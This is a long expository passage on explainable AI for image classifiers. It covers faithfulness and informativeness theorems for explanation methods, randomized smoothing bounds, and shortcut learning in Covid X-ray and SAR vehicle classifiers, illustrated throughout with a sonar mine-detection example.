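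If the operator instead suspects that the label depends on a timestamp, the right test is comprehensiveness, with the timestamp as the region. A large fall in the score would confirm the suspicion, but a small fall would not fully rule it out, because another peculiarity of the same sonar might be enough to produce the label without the timestamp.

Neither test addresses the operator's most common problem, telling mines from objects that resemble them. For that, the altered inputs should be echoes from objects that might really be on the seabed, such as rocks and oil drums of a similar size. A navy could compare these with the original echo and check whether the features on the map are what make the classifier's scores differ. Shanklin and colleagues' scheme allows such comparisons, although the measures they discuss blank out, delete or disturb parts of the original input.

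Even this test would not show that the label is right. All three formulas contain the classifier's scores, and none contains the fact of whether a mine is there. A map can get a perfect result on any of them for a false alarm. The operator still needs separate evidence that the marked features belong to mines. (How far one faithful map narrows down the classifier's behaviour on other images is a further problem.)

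### When explanations agree

An operator who cannot run any of these tests might compare several explanation methods and trust what they have in common. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) defends a version of this idea, which it calls explanatory robustness. If methods with different weaknesses give the same explanation, that explanation is less likely to be the result of any one weakness.

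In practice, explanation methods often disagree, as Krishna and colleagues found when they compared six of them. Schuster and Boge cite research in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed. They apply their criterion only to methods with the same explanatory goal, because methods with different goals may explain different things. A model's supplier can also make explanations misleading, for instance by choosing the method that gives the most reassuring ones.

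Agreement between explanation methods does not show that they match the model's reasoning either, because they may all be wrong together. Occlusion gave a score of zero to both the highlight and the shadow on the mine classifier that needs only one of them. A small change to either feature does not change the classifier's output, so a plain gradient map would probably also give both zero, and the two methods would agree on a wrong answer. LIME, SHAP and occlusion all commonly work by blanking out patches of an image, and the altered images can mislead a classifier in the same way whichever method made them.

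Schuster and Boge therefore want each method to pass a test of its own before anyone compares it with others. It should give similar explanations in similar cases and different explanations in different ones. If $z$ is an image together with its label, $X(z)$ is the explanation, and $d'$ and $d$ measure the distances between cases and between explanations, the two conditions are

$$d'(z_i, z_j) < \varepsilon \Rightarrow d\big(X(z_i), X(z_j)\big) < \delta,$$

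$$d'(z_i, z_j) > \varepsilon' \Rightarrow d\big(X(z_i), X(z_j)\big) > \delta'.$$

They allow exceptions to the second, since different images can have the same explanation. They also apply both conditions to whole models, so a trained network and a scrambled one should get different maps. They overstate Adebayo and colleagues' result when they say it showed that most saliency maps break this rule, because plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Rudin gives a clearer example of failure, a photograph of a dog whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly identical.

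The first condition is open to doubt. A classifier may label two similar sonar images "mine" for different reasons. For example, the shadow in one image may be slightly too short to count, so the classifier relies on the highlight instead. A faithful method should then give two different explanations, but a method that hid the difference would do better on the test. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee correctness. They leave it to future experiments to test how closely the two are related, using cases where researchers know the correct explanation.

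### Reasons given in words

Studies cited by Gong and colleagues suggest that when a vision-language model explains its answer by writing that it sees a cylindrical object with a long shadow, it may not have reached the answer that way.

Measuring how often this happens is difficult. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis on models that work with text, examines whether existing measures of faithfulness for written reasoning are reliable. Until researchers settle that, a single percentage for how often models give their real reasons would mean little, because it would depend on the measure as much as on the model, as it does for heat maps.

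An engineer can still check a particular reason. If the explanation includes a long shadow, the engineer can shorten the shadow in the image and run the model again. A changed answer shows that the shadow mattered, but an unchanged one is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the shadow or had another sufficient reason.

Starting with a cue that should not matter is more revealing. Suppose the model labels an echo "rock", and the engineer adds a timestamp like those on the training images of mines. If the answer changes to "mine", the timestamp must have caused the change, because nothing else in the image is different. The engineer should repeat the test several times, since these models can give different answers to the same question. If the model's written explanation then cites the object's cylindrical shape and does not mention the timestamp, it has left out what changed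 the answer. The shape may also have contributed, but it was present when the model answered "rock".

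## How much an explanation can reveal about the model

An explanation can be completely faithful to a classifier and still tell the operator nothing new about it. For example, the software could explain a score of 0.93 by repeating that the score is 0.93. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* to separate faithfulness from a stricter requirement, that an explanation should narrow down how the model could behave on other inputs. They prove that several common methods don't meet this requirement unless the user already knows that the model is simple.

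### Which models are still possible

Their definition works by elimination. An operator starts with some background knowledge, for instance that the classifier is a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the input) with at most ten levels. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all models that fit this knowledge. The actual model $f$ then gives the input $x_0$ a score, which eliminates every model that would have given a different one. The explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$ eliminates every model that would have come with a different explanation. Two smaller sets remain:

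$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\},$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}.$$

(If a method allows several valid explanations of one output, the second set contains the models for which the given explanation is valid.)

An explanation is non-trivial if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ is strictly smaller than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, meaning that it eliminates at least one model. An explanation can meet this condition and still reveal very little. For example, a decision tree's score is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient is zero at practically every input. A user who learns that the gradient is zero can eliminate the trees that have a threshold exactly at $x_0$. But shifting that threshold slightly gives a tree that is still possible and treats practically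 every other input the same way.

An informative explanation has to restrict the model's outputs elsewhere. Draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ inputs, and write $\mathcal{F}|_S$ for all the lists of outputs that models in $\mathcal{F}$ could produce on it. The explanation is informative for sample size $n$ if

$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0.$$

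The condition requires a nonzero chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation excludes a combination of outputs that the prediction alone would allow. An explanation method is informative for $\mathcal{F}$ if the condition holds for every model in $\mathcal{F}$, almost every input and every large enough sample size. It is fully uninformative if, for every model and almost every input, the condition fails at every sample size.

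How much an explanation reveals about the model depends on what the operator already knew. For example, an operator who knows the model is linear can determine it completely from its score and gradient at one point. If the operator already knew that gradient, an explanation that reports it adds no information.

### Same score, same slope, different label

Suppose a mine classifier uses a single number $x$, the length of the shadow divided by the length of the highlight, and labels a contact "mine" if the score is positive. A contact with $x = 1$ gets a score of 1, and the explanation gives the gradient there, which is also 1. Two of the models that fit are

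$$f(x) = x \quad\text{and}\quad g(x) = x - 50(x-1)^2.$$

As an explanation, the gradient is equally faithful to $f$ and $g$, but an operator who concludes from it that a longer shadow makes a contact look more like a mine would be right only about $f$. The score from $g$ rises only until $x = 1.01$. At $x = 1.2$, where the shadow is 20% longer, $f$ gives 1.2 but $g$ gives $1.2 - 50 \times 0.04 = -0.8$, so under $g$ the contact gets the opposite label.

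Now suppose the operator also knows that the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, stays between −2 and 2. This rules out $g$, whose second derivative is −100. Any model $h$ that remains must satisfy

$$h(1.2) \ge h(1) + 0.2\,h'(1) - \tfrac{2}{2}(0.2)^2 = 1 + 0.2 - 0.04 = 1.16,$$

so the label at 1.2 is certainly "mine". By the same calculation, the score is positive everywhere from 0.39 to 2.61.

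A limit on the slope alone would not be enough. Between 1 and 1.2 the slope of $g$ is never steeper than 19, so a known limit of 20 would not rule out a model that behaves like $g$ there. That limit does guarantee that the score is positive for inputs between 0.95 and 1.05, but this follows from the limit and the score of 1, without the help of an explanation.

Günther and colleagues prove the general result for gradients by modifying an arbitrary model $g$ that fits the prediction. For any finite sample of other inputs, there is almost certainly a small ball around $x_0$ that contains none of them. They replace $g$ with $f$ in the inner half of the ball and join the two smoothly in the outer half. The new model has the right score and gradient at $x_0$ and gives the same outputs as $g$ on the whole sample. The gradient therefore doesn't rule out any outputs on the sample that the prediction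 alone allowed.

If the slope has a known limit, this join might be too steep. They therefore add a fine ripple to $g$ instead, which in one dimension is

$$\tilde{g}(x) = g(x) + \frac{1}{k}\sin\!\big(k\,(f'(x_0) - g'(x_0))(x - x_0)\big)\,\varphi(x).$$

Here $\varphi$ is 1 at $x_0$ and falls to zero before any sample input. The ripple is at most $1/k$ high, but its slope at $x_0$ is exactly the correction needed. A limit on curvature prevents this, because a slope at $x_0$ must then persist for some distance around it.

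### Shapley values, rules and counterfactuals

Shapley values depend on the model's scores far from $x_0$, but the version that replaces missing features with values from other inputs can still be evaded. It uses only the model's average score and its scores on inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can put every sample input in its own tiny box, away from all of those inputs, and give it any score. This is true even of models that add up one tree per feature, where Shapley values correctly recover each feature's contribution at $x_0$. But a tree with three levels has at most eight boxes and soon runs out of them.

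The theorems also cover anchors, which are if-then rules with a stated precision. An anchor for a sonar contact might be that 95% of contacts with a highlight under two metres and a shadow longer than the highlight get the label "mine".

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the operator knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with limited slope | limits on both slope and curvature |
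| Shapley values | a tree of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with less than 100% precision | a tree of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth or any differentiable function | a limit on the tree's depth, or a limit on the slope and the counterfactual's score |

An anchor with 100% precision is informative for trees of any depth, because every input in the region it describes has the same label. The nearest possible counterfactual is also informative, because every input closer to $x_0$ must have the original label. But the search methods used in practice do not guarantee finding the nearest one. Any other counterfactual can still be informative if its score and a limit on the slope are known. For example, if the score is −0.5 and the slope never exceeds 2, every input within 0.25 of the counterfactual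 also has a negative score.

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as their regions do not overlap), because a flexible enough model can match each one by changing its behaviour in a tiny region.

The result for anchors also shows how strict this standard is. An operator who knows that 95% of contacts in a region get the label "mine" has good reason to expect that label for the next one. The anchor still counts as uninformative under the definition, because it doesn't rule out any particular list of labels with certainty. An explanation that is uninformative in this sense may therefore still be evidence about the model. Günther and colleagues leave it to future work to let users rule out models with high probability rather than certainty.

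### No better than a coin toss

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result, that complete and linear attribution methods can fail to beat random guessing on specific questions, such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise the score. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline's score. It is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sums of its attributions for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

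This can happen with a single feature. Suppose one model's score is $x$. Another's rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls at a constant rate, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. With a baseline of 0, both scores have changed by 1 at $x = 1$, so any complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1. But increasing $x$ to 1.2 raises the first score to 1.2 and lowers the second to 0.6. Because the attributions are identical, a rule that infers the direction from them and recognises the rising score with probability $p$ also mistakes the falling score for a rising one with probability $p$, which is no better than guessing.

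Neither of these scores is ever steeper than 4, so knowing a limit on the slope would not help. Having more features would not help either, because if the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each feature only its own function's total change from the baseline. Plain gradients, which are not complete, do give the right direction, but only for very small changes, as with $g$ above.

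The direct way to distinguish the two models with an attribution of 1 is to run them at $x = 1.2$ and compare their scores. This requires running the classifier on altered inputs, which an engineer can do but an operator looking at one heat map cannot.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features can fail even for extremely simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and that attributions to whole groups can succeed. Günther and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two features always have the same value and the model is constant on each cell of a known grid. Shapley values are uninformative here if the models' average score is zero, because changing a model's output for feature combinations that never occur changes the Shapley values without affecting any real prediction. Highlights and shadows on sonar images usually occur together, so an operator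 might learn more from one attribution for the pair than from a separate one for each.

### From tables to images

Günther and colleagues prove their theorems for tabular data and leave images to future work. The negative result for gradients should carry over to images, since the proof needs only a small ball around one image with no other sampled images inside it. The positive result is less certain to carry over, because a gradient covers changes to every pixel, and most such changes would turn a sonar image into something no sonar could produce. The slope in those directions might reveal little about real echoes.

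Trained networks are also far from arbitrary functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks to learn a yes-or-no rule about seven binary inputs, using 64 of the 128 possible input combinations. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ rules fit those 64 perfectly, and choosing one at random would give chance results on the other 64. The networks did much better when the true rule was simple, because they strongly favour rules with short descriptions. An operator might therefore reasonably consider $g$ less likely than $f$. But this preference is only a tendency. It weakened when the initial random weights were more widely spread, and it does not limit slope or curvature.

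Image classifiers can change abruptly in practice. Vandenburgh cites work by Su and colleagues, who changed a network's label by altering a single pixel. Heat maps can also change while the label stays the same. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, made 100 noisy copies of each photograph and computed a heat map for each copy. They certified a pixel if it was consistently among the most important ones, or consistently not among them. For certified pixels, a theorem guarantees that no alteration up to a distance of 0.10 changes this result. (Spread evenly over one of their photographs, that is less than 0.0003 per colour value, if these run from 0 to 1.)

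Most gradient-type maps computed at the level of individual pixels had almost no certified pixels, so nobody can rely on their stability. This does not prove that tiny alterations would change the maps, because the noise in the test was much larger than 0.10. A stable map can also be uninformative. Maps computed from gradients at a network's last spatial layer had many certified pixels, but they showed a nearly constant grid that located objects no better than chance.

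Engineers can make a network robust, for example by training it on images altered to fool it. The gradients of ordinary networks usually look like noise, while those of robust networks often resemble the object in the image. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found the same effect with randomized smoothing, which combines a network's outputs for many noisy copies of an image.

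Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, suggest that robust networks become insensitive mainly to unrealistic changes, so their gradients describe realistic ones. They trained networks to different levels of robustness and compared their gradients with the changes an image generator would make to a noisy picture to make it realistic. The similarity increased with robustness up to a point, then fell, as did accuracy. In another test, they added a letter "A" to pictures of digits. The robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and this difference was larger than for an ordinary network.

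This makes it more plausible that gradients of robust image classifiers describe changes that matter. But an operator cannot tell from a readable map how quickly the slope changes. Srinivas and colleagues' explanation also assumes that the background is unrelated to the label. If all the mine images in the training data come from one make of sonar, that sonar's peculiarities help predict the label, and even an ideal classifier's gradients could highlight them.

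### What to report besides the heat map

An operator doesn't need to know that the whole model is smooth. Günther and colleagues prove that, for models with bounded slope, a gradient becomes informative if the software also reports a radius $r$ and a constant $\delta$ such that

$$\|\mathcal{E}(f,x) - \mathcal{E}(f,y)\| \le \delta\,\|x - y\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $y$ within $r$ of $x_0$. In the shadow example, a slope of 1 with $r = 0.3$ and $\delta = 2$ would guarantee a score of at least 1.16 at $x = 1.2$, even if the model behaved wildly beyond 1.3. To reach such a conclusion from a heat map, the operator would also need the score, the threshold for the label, and the sign and size of each slope. Colours alone do not provide these. The certificates that Anani and colleagues compute are not a substitute, because a pixel can stay among the most important while its effect on the score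 changes a lot.

Randomized smoothing could supply the missing limits. If a classifier averages scores between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the slope of the averaged score cannot exceed about $0.4/\sigma$ in any direction, and its curvature cannot exceed about $0.48/\sigma^2$. A navy could therefore report a limit on how quickly the map changes if it used this averaged score for the label and SmoothGrad with the signs kept for the map. More noise gives tighter limits but makes the classifier less accurate.

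Smoothing can also guarantee the label without a heat map. If the software gives an image the label that wins most often among noisy copies, that label stays the same for all alterations up to

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning label's share, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and shares of 95% and 5%, $R$ is about 0.25. For an operator who only wants to know whether a slightly different image would have got the same label, this number is more useful than a map.

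However, safety depends on which situations could easily have arisen, and the images of these situations may have very different pixel values. Vandenburgh points out that a patient who stands a few centimetres to one side is in almost the same situation, but the X-ray may differ at most of its pixels. Similarly, a sonar vehicle on a slightly different course would record the same mine in a different position and with a different shadow. A radius of 0.25 might not cover any of these images. Limits for quantities that vary at sea, such as the angle of the sonar or the length of the shadow, would be more useful.

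Even then, the operator would learn only how the classifier labels nearby cases, and the label may be wrong. Suppose the contact at $x = 1$ is a mine, but oil drums in the area produce echoes with $x = 1.2$. The slope and the curvature limit together guarantee that the classifier would label those drums "mine" too. An operator who knew about the drums could then conclude that the alarm is unsafe.

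## Classifiers that respond to the background instead of the object

A classifier whose "daisy" label responds to background vegetation has learned a shortcut, a feature that appears with the target in the training data but is not part of it. Researchers have studied the same problem extensively in chest X-rays and radar images of vehicles.

### Covid X-rays from two collections

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported networks that could detect Covid in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected a problem with the training data. Developers had often taken Covid-positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another. Any difference between the collections, medical or not, then separated the two labels perfectly.

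DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way on two datasets. The first combined 112,120 X-rays without Covid from one American hospital with 408 images from journal figures and websites, of which 312 were Covid-positive. The second seemed less risky, because its 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive X-rays all came from the region of Valencia in Spain. They tested each network on new images from its own dataset and on images from the other. Each score is the chance that the network ranks a random positive X-ray above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

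| Training data | Score on new images from the same sources | Score on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital, journals and websites | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

On the other dataset, the first network lost about half of its performance above 0.5, and the second lost about 60%. The gap remained with simpler networks. It also remained when the only Covid cases counted were those in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so the networks were not just failing on infections that X-rays don't show.

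The researchers computed saliency maps to find out what the networks had learned, using a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left and right sides of the body, arrows on images taken from journals, the edges of the image, and the diaphragm. On one positive X-ray, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

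The researchers also trained image generators to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of Covid, but they also often added or removed letters and altered the borders. On the altered images, the classifiers' scores fell to 0.14 and 0.11, so they usually ranked the images the wrong way round. The classifiers must have relied on something the generators changed, but this test doesn't show which changes mattered.

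Editing the X-rays by hand showed that the letters affected the network's estimates. When the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, the estimated probability of Covid for the negative one rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four raised it more. But the letters were one of several cues. Swapping them lowered the estimate for the positive X-ray more than any random patch did, but only from 99.995% to 98.8%, which would not have changed its label.

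Testing a classifier at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam came from the front or the back, in both datasets. If more men than women have Covid everywhere, a classifier that responds to sex will keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of Covid accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. That estimate is rough, because it treats the score as a sum of separate parts, but the edited images leave little doubt that the networks used shortcuts.

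Pneumonia classifiers had shown the same weakness two years earlier. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a network trained on images from two hospital systems scored 0.931 on images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking patients by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system, without looking at any X-ray, scored 0.861.

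### Recognising tanks without the tank

The US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA released MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, in the late 1990s. The vehicles, which include T-62 and T-72 tanks, all stand on flat grassland. Networks train on images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below horizontal and are tested on images taken at 15 degrees, where their accuracy is now about 99%.

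*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces doubts about these scores back to 2004. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained a network on only the ground around the vehicles, and it identified the vehicle in over 40% of images, compared with 10% for guessing. In 2021 Belloni and colleagues removed the ground from a trained classifier's input images, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Covering the vehicle instead reduced it to 27%.

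Zhou and colleagues' result means that the ground contains information about which vehicle is on it. Belloni and colleagues' result suggests that a classifier trained on whole images depends on the ground, but their classifier had presumably never seen a vehicle on a blank background and may have failed partly for that reason. Hooker and colleagues found the same problem when they deleted pixels from photographs. The vehicle alone is enough to identify it, since Shaya's network reached 98.5% when trained and tested without most of the ground, but training on whole images does nothing to restrict a network to the vehicle.

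Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much the ground contributes to classification. They divided each MSTAR image into vehicle, shadow and ground, replaced omitted regions with noise, and computed each region's Shapley value for the correct label in eight networks. The table shows four of these networks.

| Network | Ground | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
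|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

The ground had a larger share than the vehicle in four of the eight networks. ConvNeXt-Tiny depended on the ground most and also had the highest test accuracy, so the accuracy did not reveal this dependence.

The networks respond to the ground partly because vehicle types differ in how much brighter they are than the ground around them, and these differences are nearly the same in the training and test images. Even on flat grassland, the height and moisture of the plants affect the radar echo. When Li and colleagues randomised the brightness ratio between vehicle and ground, the ground contributed a smaller share of the score, but the larger networks still used its texture. For the four vehicle types with the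 lowest ratios, the vehicle's Shapley value in A-ConvNet was negative, meaning that adding the vehicle to the image lowered the network's score for the correct label on average.

### A harder benchmark with the same weakness

ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection, has images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Its makers criticised MSTAR for using a single grass field. Shaya tested whether networks could still use the background to identify the vehicle despite the extra variety. Separate networks were trained on whole images, on images with the vehicle blanked out, and on images with everything outside a square around the vehicle blanked out. Shaya averaged the results over three training runs.

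| Test | Guessing | Whole image | Ground only | Vehicle only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 10% | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 2.5% | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 2.5% | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |

For the ground-only test on MSTAR, Shaya blanked out everything except a frame 16 pixels wide. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always centred, so another network was given only the position of the blank square. It scored 5.2%, too little to explain the 63.3%. However, the same-scenes test may be unusually easy because it divides the images at random, which probably puts nearly identical views of the same vehicle on the same patch of ground in both the training and test sets.

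A high score from the ground alone does not prove that a network trained on whole images uses the ground. The new scenes provide better evidence. These networks trained on sandstone and bare soil and were tested in a factory area, a city and woodland. In all three, the network trained on whole images did worse than the one that saw little more than the vehicle, so the ground must have misled it. But the ground explains only part of the failure. The vehicle-only network also fell, from 94.7% in the training scenes to 30.8% in the new ones. (Its square still contained some ground, since a typical vehicle's bounding box fills less than a third of it.)

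Pretraining on radar images did not help. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them, was as accurate as Shaya's main network on whole images from both collections, but 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate on images that showed only the ground. In the new scenes it scored only 16.8%. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background than the main network does, but the ground-only test shows only that it can extract more information from the background.

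### What the operator knows

Suppose a classifier of this kind outputs the label "tank" and an operator believes it. There is a tank, but the classifier gave the label mainly because of the grass. The operator does not know this and is wrong about what the classifier responds to.

Whether the operator knows that there is a tank depends on what else could have been on that grass. If a truck could easily have parked there and would have received the same label, the operator's belief is true but unsafe, much like Henry's belief about the barn. Accuracy of 99% on that field does not make the belief safe if it was measured when only tanks parked there. Vehicles move, so it is risky to assume that this will stay true. The classifier might also miss the same tank on a road.

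The conclusion may be different if everything on this kind of ground is a tank. It isn't enough for the operator that every tank stands on this kind of ground. If ten tanks and 30 trucks are all parked on wet grass, a classifier that responds to wet grass will find every tank, but only a quarter of its "tank" labels will be right.

Now suppose that everything on that ground really is a tank, and will continue to be. This may be because tanks leave deep tracks there that no other vehicle leaves. An experienced scout can know from tracks that a tank is nearby, and there seems to be no reason a classifier could not provide the same knowledge. Or there may be a standing order that only tanks may use the field. The label is then like a sign on the gate that reads "tank park". People learn things from signs, and if the order could not easily change, the operator's belief is reliable and safe, so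 this operator seems to know that there is a tank.

The operator would still be wrong about what the label tracks, and so about what will happen when the order lapses. An accurate explanation could even cause an operator to lose knowledge. If a heat map coloured only the grass, an operator who had never heard of the order would have good reason to stop believing the label, although it was right and would have stayed right.

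Researchers disagree about whether such a classifier is faulty. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed how researchers decide that a correlation is "spurious" and found that very few use the statistical definition, a correlation that isn't causal. Instead, they ask whether the feature is relevant to the task, whether it will hold for new data, whether a person would use it, or whether using it does harm. A background that always appears with the tank is irrelevant to the task, even though it will hold for new data. Bell and Wang give the example of the brightness of the night, which does not cause the tides but could help predict them, because both depend on the moon.

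Even a reliable shortcut can mislead someone who combines the label with other information. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave describes a classifier that infers from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and therefore more likely to have Covid. He says this shortcut is "not wrong per se", but that doctors would not expect it. A doctor who had already considered the patient's age would count age twice by also relying on the label. If age doubles the odds of Covid, counting it twice quadruples them. An operator who already expects tanks on that field would make the same mistake by treating the label as new evidence.

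### When nobody has mentioned the shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues' maps exposed real shortcuts, but the researchers were already suspicious of the data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who have no such suspicion. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in the training images for one label. They counted a network as relying on the planted feature if adding it to other images changed the network's prediction to that label for more than 85% of them.

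Gradient-type maps marked the tag when it was in the image, but they also tended to mark it for networks that did not use it. On hand X-rays, the similarity between plain gradient maps and an ideal map of the tag was 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.56 for normal networks. Two random images would score close to 0, and two identical images would score 1. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. None of the gradient-type methods reliably revealed the blur.

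Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a shortcut, people who had no warning gave a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested: heat maps, concepts and influential training images. Among people warned about possible shortcuts, the median was 2 with concepts but still 3 with heat maps. The explanations made people more hesitant, but only those who were warned and shown concepts clearly rejected the faulty classifiers. The concept method tests only concepts chosen in advance, so it can reveal a shortcut only if someone has thought to test for it.

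In a reply published the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human viewer with a second network, which had to tell from an explanation whether the explained network used a shortcut. They trained 100 networks with each shortcut and 100 without, and tested the second network on explanations from networks it had not seen. Given heat maps for simple drawings of shapes, the second network was right about 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square in the corner and 72% when it was noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing.

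The maps therefore contain information about shortcuts, though Cardozo and colleagues say that people often cannot see it.

But they had trained their second network on explanations from networks with the same shortcut it had to find, so its task was hardly comparable to that of someone who does not know what to look for.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* shows a version of the same effect in a classifier it trained with a white square planted in the corner of car pictures. On images without the square, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map still fell on that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple saliency map. A viewer would see colour on an ordinary corner and might well dismiss it as noise. According to the textbook, such tools can expose a shortcut, but "only if you know to check".

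Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people, who were not railway staff, a simulated classifier that judged whether someone near a railway track was in danger. Each explanation consisted of five other images that supposedly activated the classifier in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, this suggested that the classifier was using the background. An instruction video had told participants that too much similarity could mean the classifier would have trouble with other images. They mostly did not count identical backgrounds against the classifier, rating it 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied. Only five people preferred varied backgrounds by at least five points, while 14 preferred identical ones.

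### Many images or one

Developers have advantages that an operator lacks. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays. Janizek told the Allen School that a classifier may appear to behave well on a handful of images but that "problems only become clear once you look at many".

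A shortcut is a pattern across images, so developers are better placed than operators to detect one. As *ExSum* (2022) points out, people who say that a model relies on a watermark mean that it probably does so in any image with that watermark. If maps colour the corner in 60 of 100 images labelled "mine" and in three of 100 labelled "rock", a developer has found something worth testing. An operator who sees one coloured corner cannot tell whether it is part of a pattern. The operator's images may also all come from the same sonar, so its peculiarities appear in every image and don't stand out. A developer with images from several sonars can compare them, edit them and retrain the network.

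Newer methods therefore search whole datasets. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines saliency maps with maps that divide each image into parts, because a shortcut can appear in different places and in only a few images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) looks for several unknown shortcuts at once and checks them by masking the regions it finds.

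The most encouraging result for people who do not know what to look for comes from a test on sound recordings. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five false associations in training data, and the classifiers learned four of them. A program that searched the explanations for recurring sounds clearly identified three of the four and described the other, wind, as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for classifiers without shortcuts. Developers who can run such a search have reason to be less pessimistic than in 2022, but the result gives no reason to expect the same success from an operator with one explanation.

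### When the map falls on the object

A map can be brightest on the tank even when the ground contributes more in total, because its colours show the attribution of each pixel and the ground has far more pixels. In an image of 128 by 128 pixels, for example, the tank might cover 1,000 pixels, its shadow 1,000 and the ground 14,384. If the contributions were divided as in ConvNeXt-Tiny, the ground would contribute 50% and the tank 27%, but the average tank pixel would contribute about eight times as much as the average ground pixel. The map would be bright on the tank and nearly blank on the ground, so an operator could wrongly conclude that the classifier was not using the ground.

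Some shortcuts are in the object's own pixels. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative X-rays in one popular Covid dataset, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. Sharpness affects the lungs as much as the corners, so a classifier that used it could produce a map centred on the lungs. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, give the example of networks that recognise a patient's sex from a brain scan. Clinicians generally cannot identify the features these networks use, so looking at the coloured region would not reveal the shortcut to them.

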